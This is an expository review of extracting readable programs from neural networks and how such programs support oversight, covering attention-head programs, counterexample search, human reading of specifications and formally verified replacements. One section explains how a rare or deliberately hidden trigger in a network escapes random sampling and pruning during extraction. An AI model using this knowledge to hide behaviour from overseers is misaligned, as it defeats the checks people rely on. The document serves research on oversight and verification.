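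The first test measured perplexity, or how hard the next token is to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which would turn 10 into 11.6. The test used the same simple kind of text that the programs were written from. On six question-answering benchmarks, accuracy largely held up until programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a fall of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

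The study's two controls give very different impressions:

- **A program from the wrong category.** Claude sorted the programs into six categories, and each head received a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.
- **Deletion.** Setting the head's contribution to zero did much less damage. On perplexity, the programs beat deletion throughout for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but not for the first heads replaced in TinyLlama. On question answering, the two were nearly indistinguishable until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's.

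The wrong-category test shows that the models are sensitive to where these heads attend. But the test is easy to pass, because a wrong program can be worse than removing the head. A head that normally attends to the first token may contribute almost nothing, and a wrong program would make it copy information from other words into the model's running total. The categories also overlapped too much to pass the researchers' own check for separation, so some "wrong" programs may have been close to the right ones.

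Deleting the heads is the more useful comparison. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture the function of up to 30–40% of heads. GPT-2's question-answering results don't support this, since deleting the same heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs. The researchers think TinyLlama could do without most of the first heads replaced. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because in those tests the programs preserved something that deletion removed.

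Perplexity and benchmark accuracy also measure performance, not faithfulness. Some models answered slightly more questions correctly after programs replaced a few of their attention heads, but perfectly faithful programs would have left the answers unchanged. Counting how often the original and modified models give the same answer would test faithfulness more directly.

### What an attention program leaves out

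An attention table determines which positions a head reads from, but not what it takes from them. The head's output at position t is

yₜ = Σ aₜᵢ·W·xᵢ

where aₜᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the list of numbers at position i, and W contains trained weights. Two heads could have identical tables, with one copying which word came before and the other copying only whether that word was plural. The Python programs supply aₜᵢ and leave W as it was.

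They also leave the MLPs unchanged. In GPT-2, the weights that produce the attention tables make up a sixth of each layer's weights, and the MLP makes up two thirds. Programs for a quarter of the heads' tables therefore replace only about 4% of the weights in the layers.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) also account for the head's output. They calculate rules from GPT-2's weights instead of having a language model write them. Each rule combines a score for how strongly one word attends to another with a score for how much the second word promotes a given feature. A feature is a pattern in the activations found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network. For one feature in the first layer, the strongest rule was "If" followed later by "then".

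When the attention score is high but the second score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the feature. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English", while "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature would miss this exception. Such rules appeared in over a quarter of first-layer features. About 100 promoting rules described most features well, although the test only measured whether they could separate strong activations from no activation. Descriptions were worse in higher layers, where ignoring the MLPs leaves them incomplete.

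The Python programs are also limited in higher layers because they receive only the sentence, while a real head receives the output of the layers below it. If a researcher changes something in those layers, the head may attend to different tokens, but the program's table stays the same.

### One revision compared with a counterexample loop

The worst-scoring sentences in the revision step serve as counterexamples, as in CEGIS, but they come from a fixed sample, and the method never searches for worse ones. The language model revises the program only once, and the new program doesn't have to fix those failures because the method compares only average scores. The method also doesn't require a particular level of agreement before stopping.

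Two attempts cost about nine cents, so cost can't have been the main obstacle to more rounds. A fuller loop could require each program to reach at least 90% overlap on every stored sentence. It could also have a second language model read each program and write sentences likely to break it. If a program makes every word attend to the latest comma, the second model could try sentences with no commas, or with commas inside numbers. Hayes and colleagues name repeated refinement as a next step.

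There is some evidence that letting language models choose inputs helps. Geng (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, had models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The models did better when they could choose inputs to test than when they only saw examples, partly because they could check edge cases.

Researchers who explain features have gone further in searching for counterexamples, though their explanations are usually not programs. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses overly broad explanations by finding sentences that don't activate a feature but closely resemble those that do. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that tests each hypothesis about a feature and refines it.

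This kind of search can overturn an explanation. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) tested features that seemed to detect reasoning. Adding a few typical words, such as "Wait", to text that contained no reasoning significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of these features. A language model then wrote further counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such shallow cues explain most of the candidate features.

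*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to code by having a language model write patterns in a fixed notation, such as one for "a political title followed by a last name". The patterns were about as accurate as English descriptions and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for one of the English methods. But an ordinary program can't run them, because deciding whether a word is a political title takes another language model. The method also has no revision step.

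### Programs that evolve over many rounds

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) wanted Python code that predicts a language model's next move in rock-paper-scissors. Each model played 300-round games against 15 simple bots, for a total of 90,000 moves. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the more successful programs, to search for code that predicted the moves well and was easy to read.

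Wang and colleagues included a control that the attention study lacks. They also trained a recurrent network to predict the same moves, which indicates roughly how much a program could be expected to capture. On held-out games, the programs did about as well as this network for GPT OSS 120B and better for Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1.

The simplest good program for GPT OSS 120B counts how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 count how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. However, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's models almost as well after their numerical settings were refitted. As with the attention heads, a good fit doesn't show that a program is specific to one network. Wang and colleagues call the programs hypotheses and do not claim that the models compute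 their moves this way. The search used a fixed set of games, so it never set up a game in which two competing programs would predict different moves.

### Language models that choose their own queries

The most careful test of a language model as an explainer comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from stroke patients and made three copies of each with a planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra had to write a formula that reproduced a model and list the model's problems, using only calculations and queries of the model's predictions. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules before any run.

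The formulas captured 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula fitted without a language model. They were weakest on the neural networks, at 94.1%, where the typical error would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. The formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard formula.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed that flaw first. It missed only the smallest reversed risk factor. But 60% of the checkable problem reports failed the check. Most of these described something real but small, and 15% of all checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find in the model. A script written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. Liu and Yang recommend that the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads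 it, which is how a counterexample loop divides the work.

An earlier experiment tested whether a language model would also report patterns that were not there. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks with up to 38,401 weights on simulated patient data, some with a planted relationship and some without. With a calculation tool, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and reported no false ones in the 21 runs on networks trained without it. Access to the weights made no measurable difference. Without the tool, Astra became unreliable when the network had 3,457 weights.

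The attention-head experiment needs a similar control. Researchers could run the same pipeline on a GPT-2 with random weights, where no head has learned anything. If programs fitted those heads nearly as well as trained ones, a high overlap would be weak evidence about what heads learn in training.

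## Do extracted programs help people oversee networks?

An overseer can use an extracted program to find faults in a network, replace the network, guard it while it runs, or predict what it will do in untested situations. These uses need very different degrees of agreement between the program and the network.

| Use | Agreement needed | What happens where program and network differ |
|---|---|---|
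| Finding faults | enough to suggest where to look | a false alarm, which one run of the network exposes, or a missed fault |
| Replacing the network | none, if the program does the job | nothing, because the network no longer runs |
| Guarding the network | none, if the program is provably safe | the guard may override a harmless action |
| Predicting untested behaviour | agreement on those untested inputs | a wrong prediction, which may go unnoticed |

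### Faults, replacements and guards

A program that only roughly matches a network can still reveal faults, because anyone can check a suspected fault by running the network. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) recommends that engineers inspect an extracted tree for problems, such as reliance on a feature linked to prejudice, and then deploy the original model. Even a failed extraction can help. In one case, the search for an automaton showed that an email-address classifier wrongly accepts "25.net".

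*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2024) converts game-playing networks into short Python programs made of if-else tests. One of the six tests in the Pong program uses the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake barely affects the score. But many trained controllers do badly in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Someone who read the program could predict this weakness, then test the network for it in the changed game.

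An extracted program that replaces a network can be better if it behaves differently from the network. The manual for the game Seaquest tells players to rescue divers, but the game rewards them for killing enemies, and both the network and the extracted program usually failed to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the program, which raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%, but this did not fix the network itself.

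A program that guards a network doesn't need to match its behavior either. Zhu and colleagues' shields worked because the program was provably safe, assuming the model of the physics was correct.

An overseer who wants to predict what a network will do on a specific input can run the network. An extracted program is more useful for predictions about whole classes of inputs, such as "it never approves a transfer without a signature". Such a claim carries over from the program to the network only if the two agree throughout the class, which is a demanding requirement.

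### A fault on one input in a million

Suppose a network behaves well except on one input in a million. If it handles ten million requests a day, it misbehaves about ten times a day. An investigator extracts a program and compares it with the network on 1,154 random inputs, the size of the tenth check in the PAC schedule at a 1% tolerance. The chance that any of these inputs triggers the misbehaviour is

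1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.1%.

The other 99.9% of the time, the investigator sees what a network without the fault would have shown. A clean result should therefore barely lower anyone's estimate of the chance of such a fault. Someone who started at 10% should now be at 9.99%.

More sampling helps if the fault is rare. If one input in a million triggers it, about three million random inputs give a 95% chance of finding it, which is practical for a small network. But random sampling is very unlikely to find a fault that someone has hidden well. For example, if the trigger is a particular string of eight lower-case letters, a random string of that length has about a 1 in 209 billion chance of matching it.

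Finding one input that triggers the misbehaviour may not be enough for the extracted program to show it. CEGIS would force the next program to reproduce the misbehaviour on that input, but a tree learner that tolerates errors would probably ignore one odd example among thousands.

Even with access to the weights, an extracted program can miss the trigger. A full translation of a transformer into D-RASP should include the trigger's code, but the pruning that follows removes whatever has little effect on random inputs. If pruning draws 50,000 inputs, it has about a 95% chance of never sampling the trigger, so it could delete the lines that an overseer most needs to see.

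This omission can be an advantage when the program replaces the network, because a program built from ordinary inputs would probably not reproduce the hidden misbehaviour. But it would also lose any rare behaviour worth keeping, such as the right response to an emergency.

### Can people tell what a specification allows?

Finding faults and predicting behaviour also require someone to read the program correctly, and researchers have rarely tested whether people can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret specifications written in temporal logic, a notation for describing behaviour over time, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

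A specification in signal temporal logic (STL) might require a robot to stay more than one square away from every opponent for 30 steps and to reach a flag within those steps. Siu and colleagues showed 62 people specifications like this, each with a map of a capture-the-flag game, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. Participants could answer that every such plan wins, that some lose, or that no plan can obey the specification.

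Participants were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered yes would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer yes, and when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. The format they saw, whether a formula, indented English or a decision tree, made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when they were wrong.

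These specifications did not come from networks, and each allows many plans, whereas a program gives one output per input. But an overseer has the similar task of deciding whether anything could go wrong. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, which is the opposite of searching for a counterexample.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) required two groups to draw example paths before judging whether a specification was valid. Participants in these groups had to draw one path that obeyed the specification and lost before answering that it was invalid, or three that obeyed it and won before answering that it was valid. The study had 55 participants. Guessing would score 50%, since there were only two possible answers.

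| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Chance could explain the differences in accuracy. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification. Hurley and colleagues consider this accuracy unacceptable for most real uses, and suggest that software could show people the edge cases automatically. In a game this small, a solver could find a losing plan or prove that none exists. A person would still have to judge each case for unwritten requirements, but judging one concrete case seems much easier than working out everything a specification allows.

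### Can people predict behaviour from a tree?

The results for trees and rules are better, partly because the questions are easier. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with machine learning backgrounds on tasks such as identifying groups of patients at high risk. The students did at least as well with an extracted tree of 31 nodes as with a list of rules. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), 24 students answered questions about surrogate rules, and most got everything right. One question asked for the model's most probable prediction for applications that match a given rule, which a reader can look up. Questions like these test whether people understand the explanation, so a reader could answer them all correctly even if the tree misdescribes the model.

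In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a highway, before and after reading its policy as a tree, as if-else code or as one of two kinds of text. The tree was significantly more useful for prediction, but people rated text as significantly more usable.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) gives a scoring rule for this kind of test. The rule adds the person's confidence in each correct prediction and subtracts their confidence in each wrong one. The score is how much this total improves after the person reads the explanation, which is close to the measure of usefulness that Barez and colleagues propose.

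If people prefer one format but predict better with another, their ratings are weak evidence of understanding. Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine learning practitioners, who rated the team's Pong program above those of three other methods. The practitioners didn't have to predict anything, which limits what we can learn from their ratings.

How a program is presented may still matter. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), people read specifications split into levels faster and more accurately than flat ones. However, the researchers recruited only 25 people and excluded responses with low accuracy. Some studies use tiny programs, such as the trees with two and three leaves in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024). There seem to be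 no comparable tests of extracted automata.

Kohler and colleagues argue that deep trees don't help people much, even though every test in them is simple. A computer can always list the tests that led to an action, but people can't do the whole computation themselves. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes. If it were balanced, each decision would take about nine tests, which a patient reader could follow. But to learn whether the paddle ever moves away from the ball for no reason, the reader might have to consider all 385 leaves.

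Kohler and colleagues also use running speed as a proxy for interpretability, but speed doesn't capture the problem they describe. A balanced tree with thousands of leaves is unreadable, yet it runs fast because each decision takes only about a dozen tests.

### Replacing networks with verified code

If people struggle to read programs, computers could check them instead. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people. Networks would still do the learning, but interpretability tools would turn what they learned into code, and theorem provers would check the code. MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, does the extraction step for small recurrent networks.

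They mainly argue that a proof holds however capable the system becomes, since even a very intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI of this kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their AI systems are safe. They reason that critical infrastructure already has to meet strict safety standards, and AI systems may soon be just as critical. Their approach combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model.

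Neither proposal depends entirely on extraction. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that people could require even an inscrutable system to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. A checker could then block any action without a valid proof, much as a shield does.

### Who writes the specification?

Verification requires a precise statement to verify. Wayne (2026) makes this point about the recent enthusiasm for AI-assisted proofs in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (TLA+ is a language for modelling software). In the toy version of Pong, it was enough to prove that the ball always comes back, but nobody has a formula for "gives no harmful advice".

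Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". In Seaquest, for example, a proof that a program earns the most reward possible would not show that it rescues any divers.

Errors in a specification are also easy to miss. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that if users misunderstand a property they have written, the tool will still apply it as written. The model of the world can be wrong too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as noting that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove that a practical system will never stray far from its original goals.

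Supporters can reply that partial specifications are still useful. Enforcing the rule "never leave this set of states" prevented every simulated failure in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even though the rule doesn't describe a good controller. Extraction also has a complete specification that nobody has to write, which is that the program must agree with the network. But this only ensures that the program is a faithful copy. Checking whether the copy is safe still requires another specification or a careful reader. The objection therefore seems strong for general-purpose systems and much weaker for narrow ones.

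### Is there a short program to extract?

Large models may contain no program short enough to read. Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could decompile a whole language model into one. Even in ARC's 432-parameter network, most neurons remain unexplained.

The facts a model stores set a lower limit on the size of any program that reproduces its answers. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record, so if a model stores the birthdays of a million people, the program needs about a megabyte.

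One reply is to put the facts in a table and write a short program that looks them up. A person would read the program, and a computer could check the table entry by entry. This works well for facts such as birthdays, but it may not work for skills such as judging the tone of a letter, because nobody knows whether a short rule for that exists.

Another reply is that verified code can be long, because a theorem prover doesn't need it to be readable. That may be true, but then safety depends entirely on having the right specification, because nobody can notice a problem by reading the code.

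### What cheaper proofs change

Another serious objection used to be that formal verification took experts years, but that is changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

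According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions at particular entry points, for inputs under 64 MB on a modelled computer.

A language model can make mistakes and still be useful for this work if a reliable checker tests its proposals, as in the counterexample loop. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, explains that a proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

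But a checked proof covers only the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. For an extracted program P and a network N, a safety argument has three lines:

1. P is safe on every input in D.
2. P(x) = N(x) for every x in D.
3. Therefore, N is safe on every input in D.

Proofs about ordinary software make the first line easier to establish, but the second line also depends on the network's weights. For a network as small as the MIPS adder, we could check it by testing every input, but a large network has too many inputs. If the program and the network differ anywhere in D, the second line is false, so no language model can prove it.

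Where an extracted program and the network agree, language models might help prove it. A model could propose an invariant that makes the proof manageable, and a checker would catch its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra has solved verification problems about small networks. But searching for a disagreement is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, so some true claims of agreement may have no short proof.

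Replacing the network requires only the first line, because N no longer runs. Proofs that take less compute are therefore much more useful to someone who wants to replace the network with code than to someone who wants to know what the network will do.
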